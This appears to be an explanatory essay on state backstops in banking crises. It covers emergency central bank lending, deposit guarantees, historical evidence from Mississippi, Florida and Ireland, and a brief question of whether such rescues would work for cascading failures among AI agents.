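# State backstops and emergency interventions in systemic crises: how much damage they prevented, and whether they would work for failures among AI agents

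## What is a backstop, and why does it matter for judging how bad a crisis can get?

A backstop is a promise by an actor outside a failing system to supply what the system has run short of. Some backstops, such as deposit insurance, stay in place for decades, while governments improvise others over a weekend. The best documented are in banking, where central banks lend during panics and treasuries buy shares in weak banks, but power grids and supplies of food, fuel and medicine have them too. Backstops are meant for systemic crises, which are failures that spread through the connected parts of a system until the whole system stops doing its job.

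Failures usually spread as a cascade, in which each failure makes the next more likely. When one bank sells its loans cheaply to raise cash, the price of similar loans falls, and other banks that hold them look weaker. On a power grid, an overloaded line shuts off and its current moves onto neighbouring lines, which may then shut off too. Many cascades stop after a step or two. *Systemic Risk*, a glossary entry from the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI), defines the financial danger as a disruption to financial services that could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance.

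### Illiquid and insolvent banks

What a bank lacks decides which backstop can help it. The economist Karl Whelan, in lecture notes for a course on banking, starts from a bank with these books (Whelan (2025), in *International Money and Banking*):

| Assets | € | Liabilities and equity | € |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 15 | Deposits | 100 |
| Loans | 95 | Equity | 10 |
| Total | 110 | Total | 110 |

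Equity is the amount by which the bank's assets exceed its debts, and it belongs to the shareholders. Suppose depositors ask for €30 in one morning. The bank owns more than it owes, but it has only €15 in cash and cannot call in a ten-year loan on demand. It is illiquid, meaning it doesn't have enough cash to pay what is due now. An emergency loan of €15 gets it through the day, and the bank can repay that loan as its own borrowers repay theirs.

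Suppose instead that nobody withdraws anything, but so many borrowers default that the loans are worth only €80. The bank then has €95 of assets against €100 of deposits. It is insolvent, meaning it owes more than its assets are worth. A €15 loan would add €15 to both its cash and its debt, leaving the €5 shortfall unchanged. To close the shortfall, the bank needs new equity or creditors who accept a loss.

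Either condition can cause the other. If the illiquid bank finds no lender and can only sell loans at half their value, it must sell €30 of them to raise the missing €15. It then holds €65 of loans against €70 of deposits, so the cash shortage has made it insolvent.

*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) uses a small model to show when a run can do this. A run is many creditors withdrawing at once, each partly because others are withdrawing. In the model, D is deposits, C is cash, L is loans, and θ is what each euro of loans will eventually pay back. The bank is insolvent when θ is below (D − C)/L. If withdrawals exhaust its cash, a receiver takes over and the loans lose a further share ρ of their value, so a run can bring the bank down whenever θ is below (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L). For Whelan's bank, with ρ at an invented 10%, the two thresholds are about 0.895 and 0.994. Below 89.5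 cents on the euro, the bank fails whatever its depositors do, and above 99.4 cents they have no reason to run. Between those values the bank survives unless they run, and this is the range in which emergency lending can prevent the most damage.

Nobody can observe θ directly during a panic. In a report on the Irish banking crisis that Whelan quotes, Patrick Honohan said the main difficulty of emergency lending is deciding whether a bank is really solvent, since a troubled bank's own assessment is likely to be too hopeful. On 29 September 2008 the Irish banks told their government that they were sound and had a temporary shortage of cash. The government guaranteed almost all their debts, and the banks turned out to be insolvent. The Cleveland Fed's *Central Bank Lending in a Liquidity Crisis* (2016) recommends lending to banks that will be solvent once markets return to normal. This test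 is sensible, but it requires a forecast during a crisis, when forecasting is especially hard.

### What a backstop can supply

Interventions differ in the shortage they address.

| Supply | How it works |
|---|---|
| Cash | A central bank or treasury lends to institutions that cannot borrow elsewhere. |
| Capital | The state buys new equity in a bank, so that the bank can absorb losses and keep lending (recapitalization). |
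| A promise | The state guarantees debts, which gives creditors less reason to run. |
| A restart | Generators that need no outside electricity bring a dead grid back, section by section (a black start). |
| Physical goods | Governments release stockpiles or ship in fuel, food and medicine. |
| Legal permission | Authorities suspend a rule, for instance by letting banks close their doors for a few days. |

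*Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space* (Metrick and Schmelzing, 2021) counts how often governments have used each kind of intervention in banking. It covers 1,946 interventions in 143 countries, beginning with a Roman credit crisis in the year 33. Lending is the most common, with 561 cases, followed by guarantees (317), capital injections (288) and changes to rules (282). Most of the others reorganize failed banks or take bad assets off banks' books. Lending and rule changes made up more than half of all interventions before 1945, but capital injections have been the largest group since 1972.

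Rescuers often need more than one kind of backstop at a time. An 1844 law limited the notes that the Bank of England could issue without gold behind them. In the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government encouraged the Bank to exceed the limit and promised a bill to protect it from the legal consequences (Grossman and Rockoff 2015, *Fighting the Last War*). The Bank had cash to offer only because the government allowed it to exceed the limit.

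The rescuer need not be a state. Grossman and Rockoff include groups of private banks and wealthy individuals among those who have acted as lender of last resort, lending in a panic when nobody else will. Such rescues are hard to classify as outside help or self-help, because a bank that saves a rival is outside the failing firm but inside the banking system. We count that bank as a participant.

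Backstops also change behaviour before a crisis begins, because those who expect someone else to bear part of a loss take more risks. This is called moral hazard. Calomiris, Flandreau and Laeven (2016), in *Political foundations of the lender of last resort*, argue that until the 1980s most countries limited it by rescuing selectively and making banks share the losses. They argue that the more generous protection that spread after the Second World War, and especially after the 1970s, has encouraged the crises it covers. They also grant that a known commitment to act in a systemic crisis can calm markets, so the expectation of a rescue can make panic less likely even though it can also make a crisis more likely.

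### The argument from past crises

Suppose someone wants to know how much harm a large group of actors can do when none of them intends it. Past crises look like the natural evidence, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Some past crises had no single culprit. The harm emerged from many parties acting for their own reasons, such as depositors protecting their savings and banks selling assets to stay open.
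2. These crises struck systems on which whole societies depended, so the worst of them indicate how much harm emergent collective failures can do.
3. Even the worst of them ended, and the societies recovered.
4. Future failures of the same kind are therefore unlikely to do much more harm than the worst on record.

The conclusion would be reassuring about groups of AI agents (AI systems that make payments, trade or run software with little human supervision). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists cascading security failures among the dangers of such groups. But Bales (2025) objects to the conclusion in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, because an AI-driven system would be unprecedented and its harms might be too. There is also a more general reason to doubt the third premise. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes disruptions that each look survivable but wear down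 resilience until some trigger causes a collapse with no recovery. In that case, past recoveries would be weak evidence of recovery from the next disruption.

Even for ordinary banks, though, the argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps, because the recorded harm is only what remained after rescue.

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026), the standard list of modern banking crises, records 164 between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. To qualify, a crisis must involve significant distress in the banking system and significant intervention, defined as at least three of six measures such as large-scale lending, guarantees or nationalizations. (Very severe losses qualify without the second condition.) Laeven and Valencia consider intervention partly because policy can mitigate, delay or transfer the losses that would otherwise reveal a crisis. In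 the median crisis, emergency lending peaked at 20% of deposits and foreign liabilities. In high-income countries, the median shortfall in output from its earlier trend, added up over four years, was about 32% of one year's GDP. That figure already reflects any effect of the lending. It also reflects other shocks of the period, and Laeven and Valencia warn against attributing all of it to the banking crisis.

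A successful rescue can keep an episode off a list of crises. On 9 March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits. The authorities protected all its depositors, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, opened a new lending facility. Laeven and Valencia leave the episode out because early intervention stopped the runs from becoming systemic. In 1890 the London merchant bank Baring Brothers was stuck with Latin American debt it could not sell. The governor of the Bank of England had a guarantee fund fully subscribed before the public heard of the trouble, and no panic followed. Grossman and Rockoff think the rescue surely spared Britain a banking crisis, but a ranking of crises by damage would show almost nothing for that year.

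### Three reasons why a crisis stops

A crisis may stop where it does because someone outside steps in, because the participants recover by themselves, or because the shock was limited to begin with. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) finds that strong banks typically survive runs by signalling their strength, borrowing from other banks or temporarily suspending withdrawals. The historian Elmus Wicker, whose work Correia and colleagues review in *Bank Failures*, argues that runs in the Great Depression concentrated on weak banks and did not spread indiscriminately to sound ones.

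The loss alone cannot tell these apart. Take a country that loses 10% of a year's output in a crisis, and let all the numbers be invented:

| Why the loss stopped at 10% | Loss from the same shock without outside rescue | Loss if the participants could not recover by themselves either |
|---|---|---|
| Outside rescue | 40% | 40% |
| Recovery by the participants | 10% | 40% |
| Limited shock | 10% | 10% |

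If a rescue kept the past loss to 10%, someone planning for a system with no rescuer should prepare for a 40% loss. If the participants recovered on their own, 10% is a fair guide as long as they can still do so. If the shock was simply small, the episode is a poor guide to bigger ones. A shock three times the size might cause a 30% loss, or far more if it set off a cascade that the smaller one did not.

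Real crises mix the three, and their shares cannot simply be added up. If the central bank had stayed out, private banks might have pooled their cash, so the central bank may not deserve credit for all 30 points of avoided loss. Canadian banks pooled their cash under a system of mutual support, described by Calomiris and colleagues, that lasted until Canada founded a central bank in 1935.

Besides 456 crises that earlier researchers had identified, Metrick and Schmelzing found 455 "candidate crises", episodes in which governments intervened but no standard list records a crisis. Compared with years without a crisis, the total shortfall of GDP per person from its trend over five years was 17.6% of a year's GDP for the recognized crises and 9.2% for the candidates. It is hard to tell whether the candidates were milder because the interventions worked or because the shocks were small to begin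 with. Metrick and Schmelzing claim only that the candidates deserve further study.

### Evidence about what did not happen

Telling the three explanations apart requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the intervention. Because of moral hazard, there are two versions of this counterfactual. In the first, banks had been counting on a rescue and don't get it. In the second, nobody ever expected a rescue, so the banks might have taken fewer risks and faced a smaller shock. In the invented country, the loss might be 40% in the first version and 20% in the second. Both are worth estimating, but an estimate of one can't be used in place of the other.

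Economists often use simulations to estimate how much damage a rescue prevented, as in well-known studies of the US interventions of 2008–09. They build a model of the economy, check that it roughly reproduces what happened, then remove the rescue and run the model again. This gives a figure for a whole country, but the figure depends heavily on the equations for panic, which are hard to check because few panics in modern economies have gone without a rescue.

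Natural experiments need less theory. Sometimes an accident of law or geography gives help to some banks but not to similar ones nearby, and researchers compare the two groups. The comparison understates the rescue's effect if helping one group also calms the other group's depositors. Market prices give a faster estimate, because bank shares and bonds move within minutes when a government announces a guarantee. The size of the move indicates what investors think the guarantee is worth to them, but part of that gain may come from taxpayers, so it does not measure the damage that society avoided.

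The remaining cases to look at are places and periods with no rescue. Metrick and Schmelzing mark crises in which they found no intervention, or found that officials had deliberately held back. Comparing these with rescued cases can mislead, since a government may hold back because the trouble looks minor or because it has no money, and these reasons bias the comparison in opposite directions.

The long American record before deposit insurance is probably the richest source of this kind. In *Bank Failures*, Correia and colleagues report that creditors of failed banks recovered only about 75% of their claims on average, and that recoveries were low even when a run came before the failure. They infer that most of these banks were already insolvent, unless receivership destroyed a great deal of value. If they are right, emergency loans alone would have saved few of the banks, though they allow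 that runs may matter much more in the most severe crises. Depositors also knew they had no safety net like today's, so the record is better evidence of what happens when people don't expect a rescue than of what happens when they expect one and it doesn't come.

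## How does emergency central bank lending stop a panic, and how much does it save?

Emergency lending works best against panics in which depositors have reason to withdraw only because others are withdrawing. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard account of such panics in 1983. In their model, a bank lets customers withdraw at any time but invests most of their money in long-term projects, which lose value if cut short. It pays customers in the order they arrive. On an ordinary day, only a few need cash, and the bank can easily pay them. But customers who expect everyone else to withdraw know that the bank will run out of money before it has paid everyone, so they hurry to withdraw too. A customer who doesn't need cash is therefore best off doing whatever the others do. The model doesn't determine whether a run will happen, and the projects are equally sound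 either way.

The two-threshold model of Correia and colleagues, introduced earlier, which adds loans of varying quality, can also show what an emergency loan does. Suppose a bank has 90 depositors with €1 each (D = 90), €10 of equity, €20 of cash (C) and €80 of loans (L). As before, θ is the amount eventually repaid on each euro of loans. If an official called a receiver closes the bank and collects what its borrowers owe, the loans lose a share ρ of their value, here 10%.

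- The bank is insolvent if θ is below (D − C)/L = 70/80 = 0.875.
- A run can bring the bank down if θ is below (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L) = 70/72 ≈ 0.972.

Here is what happens on either side of the lower threshold:

| Amounts in € | θ = 0.92 | θ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual value of the loans | 73.6 | 68.0 |
| No run: cash and loans, minus deposits of 90 | 3.6 | −2.0 |
| Run without help: value of the loans in receivership, against 70 of unpaid deposits | 66.2 | 61.2 |
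| Run, and the central bank lends 70: what remains after repayment | 3.6 | −2.0 |

At θ = 0.92 the bank can pay everyone if they wait. If they all run, the first 20 depositors get their euro and the other 70 share €66.2, or about 95 cents each, so nobody wants to be among the last. With a €70 loan from the central bank, the bank can pay every depositor, keep its own loans until they fall due, collect €73.6 and repay the central bank with €3.6 left over. Depositors who know that the central bank will lend have no reason to run.

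At θ = 0.85 the same loan leaves the central bank €2 short. The central bank could protect itself by lending only €35 and requiring that it be repaid first. Then 55 depositors leave with their money, and the remaining 35 share €33. This shifts the €2 shortfall to the remaining depositors without reducing it. The loan still avoids the €6.8 loss that receivership would have caused, which is an argument for helping even insolvent banks for a while. But a bank with no equity left may use the extra time to gamble, since its shareholders have nothing more to lose.

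Correia and colleagues also let the bank borrow from other banks, up to a share λ of what its loans will eventually pay. The upper threshold becomes (D − C)/(λL). If someone will lend the full value, λ is 1 and the upper threshold drops to the lower one, so only insolvent banks need to fear a run. Central bank lending matters most when other banks are all hoarding cash.

### The rules of Thornton and Bagehot

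Central banks had worked out how to respond to panics long before anyone wrote down such a model. The banker Henry Thornton described much of the practice in 1802, and Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, gave the best-known account of it in *Lombard Street* (1873). It is usually summarized as the rule that in a panic a central bank should lend freely, on good collateral, at a high interest rate. Bordo adds in *The Lender of Last Resort* that Bagehot wanted the Bank of England to make clear in advance that it was ready to lend, and that Thornton would have refused to help insolvent banks, however large.

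The reason for lending freely is that banks pay depositors in the order they arrive. If depositors think the central bank will stop lending at some limit, they have a reason to withdraw their money before it reaches that limit.

Collateral means assets that the borrower pledges and the lender may keep if the borrower doesn't repay. It protects the central bank and serves as a rough test of solvency, because a bank with nothing good to pledge is probably insolvent. Bagehot wanted the Bank of England to value collateral at normal-time prices. In the example, a central bank that valued the loans at what a receiver would get for them would lend only €66.2, and the bank would still fail because it would be €3.8 short.

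The high rate is the most disputed of the three. One old reason for it was to encourage owners of gold to keep it in London when gold was leaving the country. The rate also discourages banks that could manage without help from borrowing. Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini (2009), in *Bagehot for beginners*, suggest that it also kept banks lending to one another. Banks know a good deal about each other's condition, but they stop using that knowledge if all of them can borrow cheaply from the central bank. Most modern theorists, as Bignon and colleagues acknowledge, recommend a rate of zero. The disagreement may matter less when loans are short. The bank in the example can afford about 5% in total on its €70 loan, so a rate of 10% a year would do it little harm over a month but ruin it over a year.

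Thomson Hankey, a former governor of the Bank of England, objected at the time that a promise to lend would encourage recklessness. Bignon and colleagues checked this against the Bank's archives. As the Bank's emergency lending grew after 1847, the amount of bad debt among the bills it accepted fell, because it became stricter about which bills it accepted. So generous lending need not increase moral hazard if the lender stays strict about collateral, though this evidence doesn't cover lenders that relax their standards.

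Some economists doubt that central banks can follow the rules, because solvency is hard to judge in a panic. Bordo reports that Charles Goodhart would for this reason allow temporary help even to insolvent banks. Marvin Goodfriend and Robert King would have the central bank buy bonds rather than lend to particular banks. This would put cash into the market as a whole, and private lenders would pass it on to sound banks. The approach works only if private lenders can recognize a sound bank during a panic, and a bank can't sell its loans in large part because outsiders find them hard to judge.

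### A border through Mississippi

The effect of emergency lending is hard to measure because central banks tend to lend most where the trouble is worst. Mississippi offers a way around this problem. The Federal Reserve has twelve regional banks, and its organizers drew the border between two of their districts through the middle of the state. Richardson and Troost (2009), in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, compared the two halves between 1929 and 1933.

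The Atlanta Fed, which covered the south, followed Bagehot's rule and had rushed cash to banks in four earlier panics. The St. Louis Fed, which covered the north, believed credit should shrink in a recession because a slower economy needs less of it. It sometimes refused to lend during panics, and when it did lend, it required $2 of a bank's most liquid assets as collateral for every $1 in cash. It abandoned this policy in July 1931. If lending was what mattered, the two halves should have differed before that date but not after.

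Caldwell and Company, a financial conglomerate in Nashville, collapsed in November 1930 and set off runs in several other states, but Mississippi stayed calm for six weeks. Then, in December, the state closed three banks on one day, and the next day a larger bank turned itself over to regulators after the suspicious death of its president. Within a week there were runs all over the state. Deposits fell by nearly 30%, at a time of year when harvest money usually raised them by 20% to 30%. In the three weeks after Caldwell's collapse, the Atlanta Fed increased its loans to member banks by $2.8 million, while the St. Louis Fed's loans fell by $2.1 million. Few Mississippi banks were members, so the Atlanta Fed's cash reached most of them through larger city banks that were.

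The table shows the percentage of banks that closed, either temporarily or permanently, and the percentage that closed permanently. Each year runs from July to June.

| Year | Closed, Atlanta side | Closed, St. Louis side | For good, Atlanta side | For good, St. Louis side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| 1930–31 | 14.2 | 39.5 | 7.1 | 18.6 |
| 1931–32 | 14.9 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
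| 1932–33 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| Whole period | 38.7 | 59.2 | 26.8 | 34.4 |

The gap opened in the year of the panic and disappeared once the St. Louis Fed changed its policy. Richardson and Troost found the same pattern in a narrow band of counties along the border, where farms, wages and bank regulation were similar. They also estimated each bank's risk of closing with six versions of a statistical model. In all six, the Atlanta Fed's lending offset roughly four-fifths of the extra risk from the panic. The banks repaid their loans, and the Atlanta Fed made a profit.

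The lasting effect was smaller. Many northern banks reopened after the panic, and over the whole period 34.4% of banks in the north closed for good, compared with 26.8% in the south, about a fifth lower. This comparison slightly understates Atlanta's effect, because the south had a bad first year when the main employers in two towns shut down.

Richardson and Troost also looked at wholesale trade, which depended on banks for short-term credit. From 1929 to 1933, the number of wholesale firms fell by 18.1% in the south and 34.7% in the north. Across counties, each dollar of lending tied up in banks that the panic had destroyed was associated with a loss of about $4 a year in wholesale trade. This is plausible because a typical trade loan lasted three months, so each dollar financed about four transactions a year. Lending lost through bank failures at other times had no clear connection with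 trade. Emergency lending did not protect Mississippi from the Depression, as wholesale sales still fell by 57.7% in the south, compared with 65.9% in the north.

### The rest of the border, and Florida

To test whether the result held beyond one state, Jalil (2012), in *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression*, extended the comparison to the whole border of the Atlanta district, which also touched the Richmond, Cleveland and Dallas districts. The sample was 1,461 banks in 356 counties, all within 50 miles of the border. By the end of 1930, the share of banks that had suspended business was 11.8 percentage points lower on Atlanta's side. This implies that Atlanta's policy reduced suspensions by 32% to 48% along the two stretches of border where the panics were worst, those facing the Richmond and St. Louis districts. Jalil regards these as minimum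 figures, since calm may have spread across the border.

More than half of the 11.8 points comes from 1929, and that part is less reliable than Jalil's result for 1930, when a known panic occurred late in the year. Richardson and Troost found somewhat more closures on Atlanta's side of Mississippi in the year from July 1929, though the two studies may differ because they use different counties and calendar years.

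Jalil finds no effect from 1931 onward. St. Louis had changed its policy by then, but as far as Jalil can tell, the other neighbouring districts had not. Jalil's explanation is that more banks were insolvent after two years of falling prices and failing borrowers, and cash could no longer save them.

*Arresting Banking Panics* (Carlson, Mitchener and Richardson, 2010) reconstructs Florida's panic of summer 1929 almost day by day. In April an inspector found larvae of the Mediterranean fruit fly in Florida grapefruit. The authorities quarantined the state's fruit and destroyed infested groves, and at the end of June Congress recessed without voting to compensate the growers. Depositors began to doubt the banks that had lent to the growers. On 17 July the Citizens Bank in Tampa, which held the reserves of many small country banks, ran out of cash and closed. Within 48 hours, 18 banks had closed,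 8% of those in the state.

The Atlanta Fed flew $1 million in cash to Tampa on the day Citizens closed and delivered another $5 million the next morning. Its deputy governor also went to Tampa and announced that the Fed would send enough cash, if necessary, to pay every depositor at the city's two other large banks. Tellers stacked the money where customers could see it, and the run was over by 20 July.

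Carlson and colleagues estimate that without this help 14 banks would have failed between 20 July and 5 August, nearly double the actual number. They measured how much a small bank's risk of failure rose when the city bank it relied on failed, then assumed that the two other Tampa banks had failed as Citizens did. The result depends on that assumption, which is reasonable because, at the first day's rate of withdrawals, the Exchange National Bank would have used up its cash on the second day and everything it could sell or borrow against by the sixth. The estimate covers only those two and a half weeks and leaves out the banks in the Citizens group. Florida had 64 bank suspensions in 1929, many of them before the cash arrived.

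Florida also shows how lending can work when nobody knows whether the banks are solvent. In July, their solvency depended on whether the fly spread. If it had, many of the loans to growers would have been worth little, and the Fed's cash might have funded withdrawals from banks that were going to fail anyway. The campaign against the fly went well, and the government relaxed the quarantine from September, though the growers never got their compensation. The Fed's cash had kept the banks open until the news improved, which the Fed could not have been sure would happen when it lent in July.

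### Were the failed banks worth saving?

A serious objection to all this comes from a much larger body of evidence. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) covers American banks from 1863 to 2024, including more than 5,000 that failed. The failed banks' losses had usually been growing and their equity shrinking for years, so simple figures from published accounts predict many of the failures. Before deposit insurance, banks that failed after a run looked about as weak as banks that failed without one. This suggests that runs did not often destroy sound banks, because many of the failed banks would then have looked healthy shortly before.

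Creditors' recoveries also suggest that many failed banks were insolvent before the receiver arrived. In the two-threshold model, the creditors who remain when a bank fails recover (1 − ρ)θL/(D − C) of what it owes them, which equals 1 − ρ for a bank exactly at the threshold of solvency. So if receivership destroys 10% of the value of the loans, a bank whose creditors recover less than 90% was already insolvent. The average recovery was 75%, as mentioned earlier, and only 72% at banks that had suffered large withdrawals. For a bank with the average recovery to have been solvent, receivership would have had to destroy at least a quarter of its loans' value.

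Correia and colleagues think this is too much. Receivers took years over their work, needed a court's approval for sales and tried to avoid selling into weak markets. Runs on solvent banks account for 8% of failures before federal deposit insurance if receivership destroyed none of a bank's value, and 22% if it destroyed 20%. Government examiners at the time seem to have agreed, naming a run or a shortage of cash as the cause in fewer than 20 of over 2,000 failures. However, few of those cases come from the Depression, when such shortages probably mattered more.

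Economists and historians can disagree for decades about whether a failed bank was sound. Milton Friedman maintained that the Bank of United States, which failed in New York in December 1930, had been a "perfectly good bank" until a run destroyed it. Later historians pointed to its reckless property lending, loans to insiders and fraudulent accounts.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, partly because they count different things. Correia and colleagues average over seven decades of failures among nationally chartered banks, many of them in years without a panic. The studies of the Atlanta Fed look mostly at state-chartered banks during or close to a panic, and they include banks that closed and later reopened. In the Mississippi panic, examiners judged the assets to be good at 37 of the 67 banks that closed on the St. Louis side and 3 of the 12 that closed on the Atlanta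 side. Many sound banks closed where the Fed held back its cash, and very few did where it lent, as the two-threshold model predicts. This also means that where a central bank lends, the banks that still fail will be mostly insolvent, so their poor condition is not evidence that the lending was useless.

Panics can also lower the recoveries from which Correia and colleagues infer insolvency. After the first sales of failed banks' assets in Mississippi, examiners estimated what the remaining assets would bring. By the end of 1933, receivers in the south of the state had collected 99.3% of the estimate, and those in the north only 79.6%. Richardson and Troost attribute the difference to the larger quantity of assets that northern receivers had to sell. If they are right, ρ was higher where more banks had failed, and some banks that look insolvent in the records may have been solvent until their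 neighbours failed. Correia and colleagues also find more failures at the height of the Depression than the banks' earlier accounts would predict. But a panic can't explain low recoveries in years without one, or accounts that had been getting worse for five years. Correia and colleagues are probably right on their main point, that most failed banks had lost too much money for a loan to save them.

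Counting only bank failures leaves out part of the harm that runs do. Mitchener and Richardson, in *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression*, find that banks which survived the panics cut their lending as depositors withdrew. This explains about a third of the fall in bank lending between 1929 and 1932, more than twice as much as the failures do. Emergency cash might have prevented some of these cuts, even at banks that were never going to fail. It is unclear how much that would have helped business, since reduced lending by surviving banks in Mississippi had no visible connection with wholesale trade.

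Emergency lending has also done little about crises that begin with large losses. Correia and colleagues cite international evidence that bank lending and output fall sharply when banks lose much of their equity, even without a run by depositors. They add in their summary for the New York Fed that, since 2000, emergency loans to individual institutions have never resolved the borrower's problems without some repair to its balance sheet.

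How much lending saved therefore depends on the period and on what one counts. In a panic lasting weeks or months, prompt lending seems to have prevented between a third and two-thirds of bank closures, so without it there would have been roughly one and a half to three times as many. Over four years of depression in Mississippi, it prevented only about a fifth of permanent failures. That is close to Correia and colleagues' upper estimate of how often runs destroyed solvent banks, although the two figures measure different things. The effect on trade was smaller still. Wholesale sales fell by about 66% where the Fed had held back and 58% where it had lent, so the loss without lending was only about one-seventh larger, even if lending accounts for the whole difference.

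## Do deposit guarantees stop runs, and what do they cost?

A guarantee removes the same fear as an emergency loan, but it does so by promising depositors directly that the state will repay them all, so it no longer matters who withdraws first. In the earlier example of a bank whose borrowers will eventually repay 92% of its loans, a run leaves the last 70 depositors €3.8 short, and the state would owe them that amount if it had guaranteed their deposits. If depositors believe the promise and leave their money in the bank, the loans fall due as planned and the state pays nothing.

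If borrowers will repay only 85%, the bank is insolvent, and the guarantee costs the state €2 even when nobody runs. A central bank can choose whether to lend and is supposed to check solvency first, whereas a deposit insurer is legally required to pay regardless of why the bank failed. That legal duty makes deposit insurance more credible, but it also shifts more of the bank's losses to the guarantor.

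### Limited and blanket guarantees

Ordinary deposit insurance covers deposits only up to a limit. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank and charges the banks premiums. Depositors with more than that could lose the excess, so they have a reason to watch what the bank does. A blanket guarantee removes the limit and often also covers the bank's bonds and its loans from other banks. Governments usually announce one during a crisis and withdraw it some years later.

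Deposit insurance funds don't hold enough to repay every depositor at once, so their credibility depends on the government behind them. Between 1908 and 1917, eight American states set up guarantee funds. All eight failed in the 1920s, and only Texas depositors escaped losses. Federal insurance followed in 1933, and more than 100 countries now have an explicit scheme, according to *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline*, a research review by Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt (2024).

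Insured depositors seem to stay longer. When Denmark reduced its coverage, deposits above the new limit fell by half. A study of individual accounts at distressed American banks found that uninsured customers withdrew their money after bad news from regulators, while guarantees slowed the outflow. Other research in the review suggests that customers of highly digital banks move even insured money more readily, so insurance may be less effective at preventing withdrawals in future.

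### What blanket guarantees did in 42 crises

The main study of blanket guarantees, *The Use of Blanket Guarantees in Banking Crises* (Laeven and Valencia, 2008), covers 42 crisis episodes. Governments explicitly announced a blanket guarantee in 14 of them. Exchange-rate movements distort national deposit figures in a crisis, so the study uses banks' borrowing from the central bank as an indirect measure of withdrawals. If a guarantee calms depositors, banks should need to borrow less.

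On average, deposit guarantees did stop runs. From the month after a guarantee covering all banks, central bank lending as a share of the banks' deposits and foreign debts grew about 12 percentage points a month less than it otherwise would have. But with different start dates for the Finnish and Mexican guarantees, the estimate falls to about 10 points and could be due to chance. Plans to restructure the banks, for example by giving them new capital, had an effect of similar size in these calculations, and a clearly larger one when Laeven and Valencia counted guarantees from the month they were announced.

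The results behind the averages varied widely between countries. Central bank lending fell soon after the guarantee was announced in Malaysia, Finland and Sweden, though in Sweden it later rose again. In Ecuador the government introduced the guarantee together with a tax on every financial transaction, and people emptied their accounts to avoid the tax. In Indonesia one of the president's sons had in effect reopened a bank that the authorities had closed, which probably made official promises less credible.

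Foreign creditors kept leaving almost everywhere, even where the guarantee covered them, and in the first three months they left faster than before. Laeven and Valencia suggest that they had more to lose by staying than by leaving. Suppose a hypothetical foreign bank sees a 5% chance that the state won't pay, and would lose 40% of its money if that happened. Its expected loss is 2%, which is more than a few months' interest, and it can easily lend elsewhere. It may also fear that the government will pay residents first, or pay everyone in a currency that is losing value. South Korea guaranteed its banks' foreign debts in August 1997 and their deposits in November. In December creditors learned that the country had far less usable foreign currency than they had thought, and the panic worsened. Some of the outflow may have come from the banks themselves, which had reason to pay off foreign-currency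 debts while the exchange rate was falling.

Guarantees are only weakly correlated with higher costs to the state (about 0.3), and earlier research probably overstated the link. Patrick Honohan and Daniela Klingebiel estimated that costs might be halved without guarantees. Laeven and Valencia find that most of the link disappears after controlling for the severity of the crisis and for heavy central bank lending alongside the guarantee. Indonesia spent 56.8% of a year's GDP, but about two-thirds of that was new capital for banks, much of it for state-owned banks whose bad loans had built up over nearly a decade. Finland and Sweden kept their costs down despite giving blanket guarantees.

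### Two centuries of runs

*Two Centuries of Systemic Bank Runs* (Jamilov, König and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger dataset, which makes it possible to study effects on the whole economy. It draws on 667 sources and identifies 405 episodes of bank runs in 192 countries between 1800 and 2024. An episode counts as systemic if deposits across the country's banking system also fell at around the same time. Deposit figures exist for 339 of the episodes, and 181 of these were systemic.

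After a systemic run, output was about 9% below its expected path over five years, and lending fell by about 30%. After other runs, the shortfall was about 3%. The losses were roughly twice as large in countries where firms depend on banks as in countries where firms can easily sell bonds and shares. Most of the evidence on emergency lending discussed earlier is American, so it may understate the harm that runs do elsewhere.

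Twenty-seven of the systemic runs have no recorded economic or banking cause. One run without such a cause happened in Auckland in 1893, amid false rumours about a savings bank's investments. Somebody pushed a woman, who stumbled in front of the bank, and a crowd gathered. Passers-by mistook the crowd for a run, and customers withdrew more than £41,000. The systemic runs without a recorded cause were followed by a loss of about 5% of output. This is some evidence that panic itself does harm, although the banks may have had problems that don't appear in surviving sources. It is consistent with Correia and colleagues' finding that most failed banks were insolvent, because a run can reduce lending at banks that survive it.

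Jamilov and colleagues also found that, before 2007, the chance of a run becoming systemic was about 30 percentage points lower where there was a central bank, and nearly as much lower where there was deposit insurance. The average chance was 58%. Systemic runs were also less frequent where there was deposit insurance. Once a run had become systemic, however, neither institution made a clear difference to the loss of output. Output fell by up to 4.3 points less where governments guaranteed bank debts or central banks lent during the crisis. Nationalization, new capital and restructuring were not associated with smaller losses.

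As Jamilov and colleagues say, these findings are not causal. The bias could go either way, as in other comparisons of rescued and unrescued crises, because governments may save guarantees for the worst crises, but governments with sound finances can give more credible ones. The 4.3-point figure also excludes any guarantee that worked so well that deposits never fell, because the run then doesn't count as systemic. An earlier study of guarantees by Michael Bordo and colleagues, which Laeven and Valencia cite, found no effect on output. It is reasonable to think that guarantees reduce the damage from runs, but the 4.3 points are weak evidence of how much.

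### Ireland, 2008

Ireland's experience shows that a guarantee can stop a run and still leave the state with an enormous bill. Nobody took official minutes of the meeting about the guarantee on the night of 29 September 2008, but the Oireachtas Banking Inquiry's *The Guarantee*, a chapter of an Irish parliamentary report, reconstructs it from the evidence of more than twenty witnesses. Anglo Irish Bank, which lent mainly against property, was running out of cash, and the US Congress had just voted down the American bank rescue plan. John Hurley, the governor of Ireland's central bank, told the inquiry that Anglo would have opened the next morning anyway, with emergency loans, but he worried that news of the loans would get out and set off runs on the other banks.

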